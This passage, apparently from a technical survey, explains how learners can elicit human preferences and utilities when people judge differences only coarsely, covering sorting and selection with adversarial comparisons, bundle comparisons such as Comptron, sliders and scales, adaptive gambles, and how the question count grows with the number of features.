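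A learner *finds the best* with error kδ if the option it names is never more than kδ worse than the best one. It *sorts* with error kδ if it never places an option above another that is more than kδ better. Sorting is harder, because a learner that sorts the options has also found the best one.

### Three options that look alike

For a single outcome compared with lotteries, the guaranteed error could come arbitrarily close to δ. When options are compared only with each other, the limit is 2δ. Suppose three flats have utilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and a tenant has δ = 0.05. The tenant sees that the third flat is better than the first. The other two differences are only δ, so the tenant may prefer the first flat to the second and the second to the third, in which case each flat wins one comparison and loses one.

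The learner gets only a cycle of answers, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If it picks A, A may be the flat worth 0.40. If it picks B, the same answers fit a tenant for whom B is worth 0.40, C 0.45 and A 0.50. Whichever flat it picks may be 2δ below the best. This would not happen if the tenant could say "about equal", because the clear preferences in a semiorder never form a cycle. The learner could then pick any flat that never clearly loses, and that flat would be within δ of the best.

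Picking at random helps only on average. In the three-flat case, a random pick falls short by δ on average, but a third of the time it lands on the worst flat. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators and an Application to Density Estimation* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) extends the example to any odd number of options. One option is worth 2δ, half of the others are worth δ, and the rest are worth 0, yet every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. With many options, any method then picks an option worth 0 nearly half the time.

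### Comparing every pair

The oldest method, paired comparisons, reaches the limit of 2δ. Psychologists have used it since Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. They ask about every pair, then order the options by number of wins. Ajtai and colleagues prove that this sorts with error 2δ. Suppose x is more than 2δ better than y. Then x beats y. Anything that y beats is at most δ better than y, so it is more than δ worse than x, and x beats it too. So x has at least one more win than y and ranks above it.

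Ranking n options by coarse judgement takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For a thousand options that is 499,500 comparisons, or nearly 1,400 hours at ten seconds each. Someone who could judge precisely could find the best option in 999 comparisons.

Ordinary sorting algorithms save comparisons by inferring the order of some pairs from chains of answers about others, and errors add up along a chain. Bubble sort, for example, compares neighbours in a list, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and stops after a pass without swaps. A list to be sorted from worst to best might start with 21 options whose utilities are 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0. Each neighbouring pair differs by δ = 0.05, so the human may accept every pair as correctly ordered. The algorithm would then stop after 20 comparisons with the list in reverse order, an error equal to the full range of utilities.

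A knock-out tournament is safer, but the best remaining option can still get worse by δ in every round. A thousand options need ten rounds, so the winner is only guaranteed to be within 10δ of the best option, which is half the scale. A learner could also keep the current winner and compare each new option with it. Acharya and colleagues show that this method's error can grow without limit as the number of options grows, even if the options arrive in random order.

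### The same accuracy from fewer comparisons

To find the best with error 2δ, Ajtai and colleagues compare all pairs only within small groups. With a thousand options, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take any 32 of the remaining candidates (about √n), compare all 496 pairs among them, and choose the one with the most wins.
2. Compare this winner with every other remaining candidate, and drop all those that lose to it.
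3. Repeat until at most 32 candidates remain, then compare all pairs among these and name the one with the most wins.

In a group of 32 candidates, at least one must win 16 or more of its 31 comparisons, so each pass removes at least 16 candidates. The proof shows that the total is at most about 63,000 comparisons, an eighth of all the pairs.

The errors do not accumulate from pass to pass. If the best option survives to the end, the final comparison of all pairs selects an option at most 2δ below it. If the best option loses to a group winner in an earlier pass, that winner is at most δ below it. The same winner beats every option more than δ below itself, so every option more than 2δ below the best is eliminated in that pass or earlier. The learner then chooses only among options within 2δ of the best.

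The sorting algorithm is a version of quicksort, which picks one option as a *pivot*, splits the others into those that beat it and those that lose to it, and then sorts each part in the same way. A pivot at either end of the order would make a useless split, so the learner compares all pairs among about 45 options and picks the one with the median number of wins. This guarantees at least eleven options on each side. An option that loses to the pivot is at most δ above it, and one that wins is at most δ below it, so the split misplaces no pair by more than 2δ. Later steps never move options across the split. The method needs at most 4n^1.5 comparisons, or about 126,500 for a thousand options.

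### How much accuracy buys how many comparisons

A learner that accepts an error of 3δ or 4δ can ask fewer questions. To find an option within 3δ of the best, it splits the options into groups and draws up a shortlist from each that is certain to contain something within δ of the group's best. It then runs the 2δ method on the combined shortlists. When sorting, the learner saves questions by using fewer comparisons to choose pivots. It takes the medians of small groups, then the medians of those medians, and each extra level adds another δ to the error.

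The matching lower bounds apply to *deterministic* methods, which make no random choices. Ajtai and colleagues imagine a human who always favours the option with fewer wins so far. One win proves only that the loser is at most δ better than the winner, and a chain of k wins proves only that the last option is at most kδ better than the first. A learner can therefore guarantee that an option is within kδ of the best only if chains of at most k wins lead from it to all the others. This human distributes wins so evenly that short chains reach few options, and some utilities that fit the answers always make the learner's error as large as the missing chains allow.

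Any deterministic method needs on the order of n^(1 + 1/2^(k−1)) comparisons to sort n options with error kδ, and the paper's algorithm matches this growth for any fixed k. Finding the median takes the same order of comparisons. The bound for finding the best option is smaller, n^(1 + 1/(2^k − 1)), because only that option must be linked to the others by chains of comparisons. The table gives these growth orders for n = 1,000, without constant factors. Comparing every pair would take 499,500 comparisons.

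| Error | Sorting | Finding the best, lower bound | Finding the best, Ajtai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2δ | n^1.5 ≈ 31,600 | n^(4/3) = 10,000 | n^1.5 ≈ 31,600 |
| 3δ | n^1.25 ≈ 5,600 | n^(8/7) ≈ 2,700 | n^1.2 ≈ 4,000 |
| 4δ | n^1.125 ≈ 2,400 | n^(16/15) ≈ 1,600 | n^(12/11) ≈ 1,900 |

These figures are not question counts. Sorting a thousand options takes at least 8,530 comparisons even with a precise human, and coarse answers cannot reduce that number, so 5,600 and 2,400 are too low to be real counts. The constants can also reverse which method needs fewer comparisons. With the constants from the proofs, finding the best of a thousand options takes at most 63,000 comparisons for an error of 2δ but up to 215,000 for 3δ, and the 3δ method has the better guarantee only above about 59,000 options. For sorting with error 3δ, the proven bound at n = 1,000 exceeds the number of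 pairs. Ajtai and colleagues say they made only a modest effort to tighten the constants, so the algorithms may do better, but for a thousand options the proofs give no reason to accept an error above 2δ. The extra error is not small either. With δ = 0.05, an error of 4δ is a fifth of the distance from the worst outcome to the best.

The table also shows a gap for finding the best with error 2δ. An option from which chains of at most two wins reach every other is called a *king*, a term from Landau's work in the 1950s on pecking orders among chickens. The option with the most wins is always a king, but *Randomized and quantum query complexities of finding a king in a tournament* (2023) notes that finding that option takes on the order of n² comparisons. Finding any king takes fewer, but nobody has narrowed the gap between n^(4/3) and n^1.5 in over two decades. *A King for Almost Everyone*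 (Ismaili Alaoui, Lachish and Mande, 2026) reaches n^(4/3) for the weaker goal of finding an option at most 2δ below each of, say, 99% of the others. This difference matters to a learner that wants the best option, because the best may be in the remaining 1%.

### Choosing pivots at random

Choosing questions at random helps a great deal if the human's answers do not depend on those choices. Acharya and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human. The first has settled on an answer for every pair before the questions begin, perhaps from a habit such as favouring the cheaper flat. The second may decide close cases as the questions arrive, for instance by marking down an option that keeps reappearing.

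To find the best option, their learner picks a random pivot, compares it with all the other candidates, keeps only those that beat it, and repeats until none beats the pivot, which it then names as the best. The error never exceeds 2δ, by the same argument as before. With settled answers, a random pivot beats half of the other candidates on average, and the expected number of comparisons is below 2n, or 2,000 for a thousand options. But if all the options are equally good and a human of the second kind always prefers the other option to the pivot, each pass removes only the pivot, and the learner asks about all 499,500 pairs.

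The same holds for sorting. Quicksort with random pivots always keeps the error within 2δ. With settled answers, it needs about 2n ln n comparisons on average, or roughly 11,000 for a thousand options once the smaller terms are included. Acharya and colleagues prove that it needs the most comparisons when the options are distinct and every answer is correct. Coarse but settled answers therefore make quicksort less accurate without adding questions.

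For humans of the second kind, the guarantees are weaker or hold only with high probability. Ajtai and colleagues gave a random method that finds the best option with error 3δ in a number of comparisons proportional to n, and asked whether 2δ was possible. Acharya and colleagues show that it is. Their method uses random pivots, and when these fail to remove a third of the candidates, it pairs the candidates at random many times and keeps those that win more than three quarters of their comparisons. The number of comparisons grows as n · log(1/q), where q is the accepted chance of failure. This growth is the best one could hope for, but with the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for a thousand options is again larger than the number of pairs.

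*Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) gives a randomised algorithm that sorts n options with error 4δ, using about n · (log n)² comparisons and failing with probability below 1/n². Quicksort gets stuck only when many options are close together, and the algorithm uses such a cluster to estimate where the other options stand. Deterministic sorting with the same error needs n^1.125 comparisons, so randomness saves comparisons for large n, even if the human's answers are as unhelpful as possible.

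### Asking in a few rounds

In all these methods, the next question depends on earlier answers. This causes little delay when one person answers at a screen, but a long delay when questions are sent out in batches to be answered overnight. For a thousand options, the deterministic 2δ method may need about sixty passes of two batches each.

With a single batch, the learner has to ask about every pair, because any pair it skips might be the only one that matters. A second batch removes most of these comparisons. *Locally Private Hypothesis Selection* (2020), which solves this problem to analyse private data, divides n options into groups of n^(1/3). A thousand options make 100 groups of ten. Comparing all pairs within the groups takes 4,500 comparisons, and comparing all pairs among the 100 winners takes another 4,950, for a total of 9,450. Each round's winner can be up to 2δ worse than the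 best option in that round, so the final choice can be up to 4δ worse than the best overall.

Each further round would add 2δ to the error, but the same paper describes a method that holds it at 3δ with 90% probability. The learner puts the options into random groups, and in the last round it adds a random sample of the original options to the winners. If many options are within δ of the best, the sample probably contains one of them. If few are, the best option probably isn't compared with any of them before the last round, and so reaches it. With t rounds the method takes on the order of t · n^(1 + 1/(2^t − 1)) comparisons, which falls to n · log log n with about log log n rounds. The exponent is the best possible for each fixed number of rounds. The paper proves that two rounds require n^(4/3) comparisons, however large an error the learner accepts.

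Sorting in rounds is much harder. Trevisan gives a deterministic method that takes d rounds, has an error of 2dδ and uses d · n^(1 + 2/√d) comparisons. With δ = 0.05, ten rounds allow an error as large as the whole scale, and for a thousand options with ten rounds or fewer, the formula gives more comparisons than there are pairs. Another version has a better exponent for large d, but also a very large constant. Trevisan's method for finding an option of any given rank in few rounds has an error of 202δ, so on a scale from 0 to 1 its guarantee is useful only if δ is below about 0.005. These results describe how the number of comparisons grows with the number of options, and are not suitable as survey designs.

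### What a ranking still lacks

Even a perfect ranking gives only an ordinal utility function, and a ranking built from forced choices establishes less than that. The answer "x over y" shows only that x is no more than δ worse than y, so a thousand equally good options could produce any set of answers, including a consistent order from first to last. The size of the 2δ guarantee is also unknown, because the algorithms do not need the value of δ and the ranking does not reveal it.

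When lotteries are available, estimating each option's utility directly can be better than sorting the options. Suppose the learner knows the best and worst of the thousand options, and the human judges lotteries at their expected utility with the same δ of 0.05. Six gambles per option, or 5,988 questions in total, place each of the other 998 options to within 0.06, even if the human decides close cases as the questions arrive. If the learner then ranks the options by these estimates, any two in the wrong order differ in utility by at most 0.12. The deterministic sorting method lowers that to 0.10, but its bound is 126,500 comparisons, and it doesn't give the learner the utilities themselves. Sorting takes more questions because it has to compare the options with each other, whereas the gambles compare every option with the same scale.

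The weak point is the pair of anchors, the best and worst options. If the learner has to find them by comparisons, each may be off by 2δ. Suppose it finds the worst option correctly but mistakes one worth 0.9 for the best. It will then treat 0.9 as 1 and value an outcome worth 0.45 at 0.5, even if the human answers every question about gambles perfectly.

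## Can better questions reveal differences the human cannot see directly?

The error floor for forced choices applies when the human judges a small difference directly. A learner can enlarge the difference before showing it, or ask for more information than a choice. One way to enlarge it is a *bundle comparison*, or *k-comparison*, in which the human says which of two sets of k decisions has the higher total utility. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of question in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* for a different purpose, which was to find out which mistakes matter most.

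### What comparisons within one case leave out

In this setting, a learner must choose a rule from a fixed class. The rule makes a decision in every case, like a program that labels photographs of road signs. Each decision in each case has a utility from 0 to 1, and these utilities need not follow any pattern. Before choosing, the learner sees n sample cases and can ask a human to compare decisions. Its loss is the average utility per case that it gives up compared with the best rule in the class.

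Often no rule in the class gets every case right, so the learner has to choose which mistakes to accept. Bhatia and colleagues give an example with three equally common groups of cases and two candidate rules, each wrong about one group. Both rules are wrong a third of the time, so the learner can't choose between them by counting mistakes and has to know which rule's mistakes are less serious.

When there are two possible decisions, a mistake loses the case's *utility gap*, which is the utility of the right decision minus that of the wrong one. Asking which decision is better in a single case reveals which one is right, but not the size of the gap. Suppose that misreading a stop sign loses 1 unit of utility and misreading a postbox loses 0.01. If these losses were swapped, the human would still give the same answer to every question about a single photograph. Suppose also that the two objects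 are equally common and that a learner can get only one of them right. The human's answers don't help it choose which one, and the wrong choice loses an average of 0.495 more per case than the right one. More questions of this kind would not help, and neither would a more precise human.

The same problem arises when developers compare language models prompt by prompt. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), model B gives the better answer to two of three prompts, but model A has a much higher total utility because it fixes a critical medical error on the third.

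At the other extreme, a human could compare two whole rules by their total utility over all cases. The answers would directly identify the best rule, but with a million photographs the human would have to weigh a million decisions at once. Bundles of cases lie between these extremes. With a bundle of two, the human chooses whether to have the stop sign read correctly and the postbox wrongly, or the reverse. The answer shows which object has the larger utility gap between a correct and a wrong reading.

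### Comptron, step by step

Bhatia and colleagues' algorithm, *Comptron*, measures every gap against the largest one, u_max. It works as follows when k is a power of two:

1. Ask about each case on its own to find the right decision.
2. Use bundles of two to find the case with the largest gap.
3. For each case, take k/2 copies and weigh them against some number of copies of the largest-gap case. Choose that number so that the two sides would balance if the gap lay in the middle of its possible range. The answer rules out half of the range.
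4. Repeat step 3 until there have been log2 k − 1 rounds.

Suppose k = 16, n = 100, and the stop sign has the largest gap, u_max. Another photograph shows a speed-limit sign with a gap of 0.3 · u_max, but the learner does not know this value. In the first round, the human compares a program that reads eight such speed-limit signs correctly but misreads four stop signs with a program that does the opposite. Eight speed-limit signs are worth 2.4 · u_max and four stop signs are worth 4 · u_max, so the human picks the second program.

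| Round | Speed-limit signs | Stop signs | More valuable to get right | The gap, as a share of u_max, lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | the stop signs | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | the speed-limit signs | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | the stop signs | 0.25 and 0.375 |

Comptron takes the upper end of the final range, 0.375, as its estimate. The range halves in each round, so after three rounds the error is at most u_max/8. In general, the error is at most 2u_max/k. The plan takes 100 questions to find the right decisions, 99 to find the largest gap, and 300 for the three rounds, or 499 in all. Doubling k adds one round of 100 questions and halves this bound, so the number of questions grows in proportion to n log k.

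This method again uses bisection, but varies a count instead of a probability. Comparing eight copies of one gap with four of another tests whether the first gap is at least half the second, as a standard gamble with p = 0.5 would. The learner therefore gets a cardinal scale without using lotteries. It never learns u_max, but doesn't need to, because multiplying every gap by the same number doesn't change which rule is best.

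The learner then picks the rule with the highest estimated utility on the sample. It cannot estimate utilities for cases it has not seen, since those utilities may follow no pattern, but the rule should still do well on new cases if the sample is large enough for the class of rules. Apart from sampling error, not knowing the true utilities reduces the average utility per case by at most 2u_max/k times the share of sample cases that the best rule gets wrong. If that share is 10% and k = 16, the loss is at most 0.0125 · u_max per case. If some rule gets every sample case right, the loss is zero, because the learner does not need to know which mistakes matter more.

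For a human who sometimes errs at random, Bhatia and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority answer. They assume the chance of a wrong answer stays below some fixed rate under one half. If that rate is 10%, the formula in their proof gives about 109 repeats of each question in the example to be 95% sure of every verdict, or nearly 33,000 answers for the three rounds. The assumption fails in the random-answer model, where the human's chance of error approaches one half as the totals get closer.

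### The limit on bundles of a given size

No algorithm can do much better than Comptron on the hardest problems. With 16 cases in a bundle, the closest unequal counts are seven and eight, and these test whether one gap is 0.875 of another. The answers are therefore the same for any ratio between 15/16 and 1.

Bhatia and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using two kinds of case, of which any available rule gets only one right. For k = 16, the first kind makes up 48 of every 97 cases and has a gap of 1. The second kind makes up the other 49 and has a gap of either 0.990 or 0.959. The second kind matters more in total if its gap is 0.990, and the first matters more if it is 0.959, but the learner cannot tell which gap is the true one using bundles of 16. Whichever rule it picks, it may lose at least 1/194, or about 0.005, per case. For other bundle sizes, the loss shrinks in proportion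 to 1/k, as in the upper bound, though the upper bound for this example is about twelve times as large.

Some problems are easier than the worst case, and Comptron can miss the easy solution. Suppose three cases have gaps of 1, 0.25 and 0.008, and the available rules get either the first two right or only the third. Comptron compares every case with the largest. With k = 16, these comparisons show only that the smallest gap is below 0.125, so Comptron uses that figure. If the third case is common enough, say 22 in every 24, this estimate makes it look more important than the other two together, and the learner picks the wrong rule and loses about 0.045 per case on average. Comparing the smallest gap with the middle one would show that it is below 0.047, which is enough to pick the right rule.

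Bhatia and colleagues also give a method that adapts to each problem. It asks every possible k-comparison, finds the utility functions that fit all the answers, and chooses among the rules at random, with probabilities that minimize the worst expected loss. This takes on the order of n^k questions, or 10^32 for n = 100 and k = 16, so the method shows what the answers could reveal in principle but can't be used to question real people.

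### Bundling against the threshold

The humans in Bhatia and colleagues' analysis have no threshold, but bundling also helps people who have one. For example, a hospital planner with a threshold of δ = 0.05 cannot distinguish between two treatments worth 0.60 and 0.61 to each patient. If the planner instead compares giving one treatment to ten patients with giving the other to all ten, the totals are 6.0 and 6.1. The difference is now 0.1, twice the threshold, so the planner can see it.

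In general, k copies turn a difference d into kd, which the human notices when it is greater than δ. The effective resolution for a single copy is therefore δ/k. Sixteen copies reduce it from 0.05 to about 0.003. In Comptron, only half of the k cases are copies of the one under study, so the effective resolution is 2δ/k.

The argument behind the error floor does not apply to questions that compare many copies at once. That argument used two people who value an outcome at 0.32 and 0.42 but answer every standard gamble as though it were worth 0.37. When sixteen copies of the outcome are compared with sixteen gambles at p = 0.37, each person sees a difference of 0.8 between the totals, so both must answer correctly, and their answers differ.

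If the learner can use only counts, not lotteries, the limit on bundle size matters more than the threshold. Suppose the human prefers k copies of an outcome to m copies of the best outcome and k − m of the worst, but no longer does when m rises by one. Allowing for the threshold, the outcome's utility lies between (m − δ)/k and (m + 1 + δ)/k, so the midpoint can be wrong by up to (0.5 + δ)/k. For k = 16 and δ = 0.05, that is 0.034, eleven times the effective resolution. A bundle needs at least twelve copies before counts alone give a smaller error than the floor of 0.05 for a single gamble.

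Coarse answers also affect Comptron's search for the largest gap. Errors can build up if the learner simply keeps a current winner. Methods for finding the best of many options limit this error when applied to bundles with several copies of each case.

Bundles also help when luck affects each outcome. For example, one robot controller might always earn 0.3, while another earns 1 on 40% of its runs and 0 on the rest. The second is better on average, but it loses 60% of comparisons between single runs. If the human compares the totals of ten runs, the second controller wins about 62% of the time. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), a paper on training by preferences, analyses how well preferences between such batches agree with the true difference in value.

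### Do utilities add, and does the threshold stay put?

All of this assumes that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts. Ten fortnights in Bangkok are probably not worth ten times as much to one traveller as a single fortnight. The assumption is more plausible when the copies go to different people or happen on separate occasions, as with the patients. Even then, a planner may accept a smaller total benefit to avoid leaving a few patients badly off.

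Larger bundles do not solve this problem. Suppose that repeated benefits of the same kind count for less, so that m copies of a gap are worth m^0.8 times as much as one. Eight copies of a case then balance four copies of the largest-gap case when the true ratio of the gaps is 0.57, but the learner records it as 0.5. It makes the same mistake with 800 copies against 400. A mixed bundle can expose the error. Two different cases, each with an estimated gap of half the largest, should together balance one copy of the largest-gap case. If the human clearly prefers to get the pair right, the estimates are too low.

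The other assumption is that δ stays fixed as the totals grow. Under Weber's law, which describes many physical stimuli, the smallest noticeable difference is instead proportional to the amounts compared. If the planner's threshold follows this law and is 0.05 at a total of 0.6, it is 0.5 at a total of 6. The difference of 0.1 between the bundles is then no easier to see than the difference of 0.01 between single patients, so bundling doesn't help.

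The truth may lie in between. If the threshold has a fixed part a and a part that grows with the total at a rate w, the effective resolution for k copies worth u each is

a/k + w · u.

With a = 0.02, w = 0.05 and u = 0.6, it is 0.05 for one copy and about 0.031 for sixteen. Bundling shrinks only the fixed part, so the value never falls below 0.03.

The effect of bundling on random error also depends on how the noise grows with the size of the bundle. After m answers about bundles of k copies, the standard error for one copy is 2s_k/(k√m), where s_k is the noise scale for the whole bundle. With m = 100 and a noise scale of 0.05 for a single copy, the standard error is 0.01 without bundling. With bundles of 16, it falls to about 0.0006 if the noise stays the same for the whole bundle. If each copy adds its own independent error, the noise grows roughly as √k and the standard error is 0.0025,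 the same as if the human had answered sixteen times as many single questions. If the noise grows in proportion to k, the standard error stays at 0.01. Proportional growth is likely when the copies are identical, because a person who overrates a treatment for one patient will overrate it by the same amount for all sixteen.

A learner can test which pattern holds with lotteries over the best and worst outcomes, because it knows the difference in utility between them. It could ask people to compare one, four and sixteen copies of two such lotteries, and check whether the difference per copy that people need to tell the lotteries apart falls to a quarter and then a sixteenth of its original size. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that larger bundles could make answers biased and noisy, and leave the question to future work.

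The extra burden on the human is mainly arithmetic. A Comptron question involves only two kinds of case, so "eight of these or four of those" takes little reading. But the human has to multiply each vague impression of value by a number and compare the results, and someone who finds this hard may compare only the counts. Bundles of many different cases are also slow to read.

### When the limit lies in the probabilities

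A person may judge finely how good an outcome is and still have trouble with probabilities. Suppose the human understands chances only in steps of g = 0.1, so they understand a 30% or 40% chance but not a 37% chance. With the best and worst outcomes as anchors, the learner can determine only that an outcome worth 0.3746 lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

The learner can then change the anchors. If it knows one outcome worth 0.3 and another worth 0.4, it can offer a lottery between those two. A chance p of the better one makes the lottery worth 0.3 + 0.1p, so each step of 0.1 in the chance changes the lottery's value by only 0.01. In this example, the answers place the outcome being valued between 0.37 and 0.38. Anchors worth 0.37 and 0.38 would then place it between 0.374 and 0.375. The successive ranges have widths g, g² and g³, with g = 0.1. Each stage has ten intervals to choose from and takes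 at most four questions, so three stages take at most twelve. With a perfectly precise human, the learner would need ten questions for the same accuracy.

Suitable anchors are hard to find. The learner needs outcomes at the right points on the utility scale, and it must already know their utilities accurately, because any error in them carries over into the estimate. Goods that come in any quantity, such as money or days of holiday, make it easier to find an outcome of about the right value, but the learner still has to measure that value, which is the original problem.

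Lotteries can also serve as anchors. A 30% chance and a 40% chance of the best outcome are worth 0.3 and 0.4 by definition. The human would then consider a two-stage lottery, such as a 70% chance of winning the better ticket and a 30% chance of winning the worse one. This works if the human judges each stage separately. Someone who multiplies the stages out gets a 37% chance of the best outcome, which is the number they could not handle. The human also has to deal with either a second layer of chance or a new pair of reference outcomes at each stage.

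Closer anchors do not help when the human's limit is on utilities. With δ = 0.05, an outcome worth 0.3746 looks about equal to three quarters of the lotteries between anchors worth 0.3 and 0.4, and to every lottery between anchors worth 0.37 and 0.38. The learner can find out whether the limit is on utilities or probabilities by measuring the band of ties with two sets of anchors. Suppose that with anchors worth 0 and 1, the band extends 0.05 either side of the exact tie, measured in p. With anchors only 0.2 apart, a limit on utilities widens the band to 0.25 either side, whereas a limit on probabilities leaves it at 0.05. The band could also stay the same because the human judges every difference relative to the range of options on show. In that case, closer anchors sharpen the resolution for utilities too, and δ is not the constant that the threshold models assume.

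### Asking which comparison is easier

Learners can also ask about the strength of a preference. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the *distinguishability query* for training robots. The human sees two pairs of behaviours, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then states a preference only within that pair. This could spare people many comparisons they can't make, since participants in *DAPPER* (2025) called about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot behaviours indistinguishable.

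If pairs with a larger difference in utility are easier to tell apart, asking which of two pairs is easier gives the learner cardinal information without lotteries. Suppose the traveller finds Bangkok and Amsterdam easier to tell apart than Bangkok and Cardiff. Then Bangkok's utility is further from Amsterdam's than from Cardiff's, so it is above one half. The learner could conclude the same if the traveller preferred Bangkok to a coin toss between the other two. To narrow the range again, the learner needs another outcome of known utility to replace Amsterdam or Cardiff in the comparison.

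The query can even detect smaller differences in utility than a direct comparison. If Bangkok is worth 0.54, the two differences are 0.54 and 0.46, which are 0.08 apart, while Bangkok is only 0.04 from the midpoint. A human with a δ of 0.05 for both kinds of comparison could tell which difference is larger, but would call Bangkok and a fifty-fifty lottery about equal. Whether people compare differences as sharply as outcomes is an empirical question, and it seems optimistic to assume that they do.

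A more basic worry is that the ease of a comparison does not always indicate the strength of the preference. Two flats that differ only by ten euros in rent are easy to compare, but the choice hardly matters. A flat in the centre and a house by the sea may be hard to compare even when the choice matters a great deal. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects judgements of strength directly. A language model is given two pairs of responses, with the better response in each already marked, and picks the pair in which the better one wins more clearly. However, its instructions also define a preference as weak when the responses are very similar, so they do not fully separate similarity from value.

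Feng and colleagues report faster learning in simulated control tasks, particularly in classical ones where the strength of preferences matters. According to the plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons*, people also find the questions easier to answer, while the abstract says only that the authors expect a lower mental load. The human certainly has more to look at. Each query shows four behaviours and collects two answers, the same number of answers per behaviour as two ordinary comparisons, though one of the answers is about strength. (Response times can indicate strength without any extra question.)

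### Sliders and scales

Asking for a graded answer is a more direct way to learn how much better one option is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot movements by pushing a slider further towards one the more they preferred it. The learner treats each slider position as a noisy measurement of the difference in value. The slider outperformed plain choices in simulations, and two user studies suggested that it made learning more effective in practice.

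A slider reduces the number of questions needed, but it does not help the human see smaller differences. Someone who can judge a utility only to within 0.05 has about ten usable positions on a scale from 0 to 1, however finely the slider moves. Choosing one of ten positions gives as much information as log2(10), or about 3.3, yes-or-no answers, so the learner reaches the human's resolution in one question instead of four. With either kind of question, the learner cannot get past that resolution unless it can average out independent errors.

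In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), participants rated comparisons with an "About Equal" option as slightly but consistently easier than a slider, and at times as more expressive. With a slider, the human has to decide how strong each preference is and use the positions consistently across questions. The slider did better on the quantitative measures overall, although the difference in the reward that the robots achieved was not statistically significant.

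Developers often collect feedback on AI systems using scales with a few marked points. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists projects that used scales of 3 to 19 points and studies what finer scales are worth. The researchers asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5. The researchers then converted these answers to 5-point and binary scales to compare the three kinds of feedback.

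The task was to predict the distribution of 19 of these people's answers, using the answers of some of the other 20. A simple method pulls the observed distribution towards a prior guess, while a trained model can use the answers in more complicated ways. With binary answers, the trained model did hardly better than the simple method. With 5-point answers, it needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method, and with 11-point answers, about 54% fewer.

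The simple method discards most of the information in a fine-grained answer. To predict what share of the population would answer +2 or lower, it uses only whether each person's answer was +2 or lower. It therefore treats an answer of −5 the same as one of +2, although the −5 may be more informative about how others will respond. The trained model can learn to use each person's exact answer.

These percentages compare two ways of using the same answers, so they do not show that a learner would need 54% fewer people if it replaced binary questions with 11-point ones. The study also predicts a population's answers, not one person's utility function. Because nobody in the study answered a real binary or 5-point question, it cannot show whether the finer scale took more effort or made people less consistent.

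In another format, used in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, people state how much they would pay for the better response to each prompt, out of one fixed budget for all the prompts. Like a bundle comparison, this puts different cases on a common scale. People have to keep all the prompts in mind, because money spent on one is not available for another.

### Choosing the most useful gamble

The last kind of improvement keeps the same question format but chooses better questions. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) considers utility functions for an amount of money, scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible return and 1 the highest. It assumes that more money is never worse, that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before, and that the curve's slope never exceeds a known limit L. Under these assumptions, an answer about one amount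 also narrows the possible utilities of other amounts.

At each step, their learner works out the highest and lowest utility that each amount could still have and picks the amount with the widest range. It then offers a standard gamble between that amount for certain and a lottery over the highest and lowest returns, with p set to the middle of the range.

In the paper's example, L is 10. Before any questions, the curve could be a straight line from 0 to 1, or rise as steeply as allowed and level off at an amount of 0.1. These two curves are furthest apart at that amount, where the utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the learner sets p at 0.55. The person prefers the sure amount, which raises the lowest possible curve everywhere between the ends and halves the area between the highest and lowest curves. An older method, which picks the amount at random, might choose 0.7. The utility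 there must already lie between 0.7 and 1, and the answer removes only a sixth of the area.

Chen and colleagues prove that the range of possible curves shrinks to the true one as the number of questions grows. The worst-case guarantee is weak: for L = 10 and an error of 0.01, it requires about 68,000 questions. But in their numerical tests, the method narrowed the possibilities much faster than random selection and other existing methods.

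Like plain bisection, the method cannot recover from a wrong answer, and it does not improve the human's resolution. Each question is still a standard gamble, so the error floor for forced choices still applies. The human does not have to learn a new kind of question, because the computer does the extra work, solving a series of optimisation problems before each question. But the human still has to judge chances such as 55%, and usually less round numbers later on, which is hard for anyone who thinks about probability in steps of a tenth.

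## How does the number of questions grow when outcomes have many features?

Money is a single quantity, so learning how someone values it means learning one curve. But most outcomes vary in several ways. A tenant's utility for a flat, for example, depends on its rent, its size and the walk to the station. Let d now be the number of features, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Suppose the learner knows only that if no feature changes by more than some amount, utility changes by at most three times that amount. If each feature's scale from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal steps, two features give a grid of 100 cells. The utility at the centre of a cell can be up to 0.15 above or below the utility at its edges. This difference affects no other cell, so the learner can find it only by asking about an outcome inside that cell. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the learner has to ask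 about nearly every cell. At three standard gambles per cell, that is about 300 questions, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each. Ten features give 10^10 cells, which would take 30 billion questions and about 9,500 years. With d features and a maximum error of ε, the number of separate values to learn is of the order of (1/ε)^d, even if the human is perfectly precise.

The number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, d, even when people want more of every feature, as they usually do. A utility function is *monotone* if it never falls when a feature improves. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for two people with monotone utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Finding an outcome that exactly maximises the sum of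 their utilities, with a probability of at least 2/3, takes 2^Ω(d) bits of communication in the worst case. The number of bits therefore grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some constant times d. A yes-or-no answer supplies one bit, so the same bound applies to the number of comparisons.

The bound does not cover finding a nearly best outcome or pleasing just one person. But it does apply to learning two arbitrary monotone functions exactly, which is at least as hard because anyone who knew both functions could do the original task.

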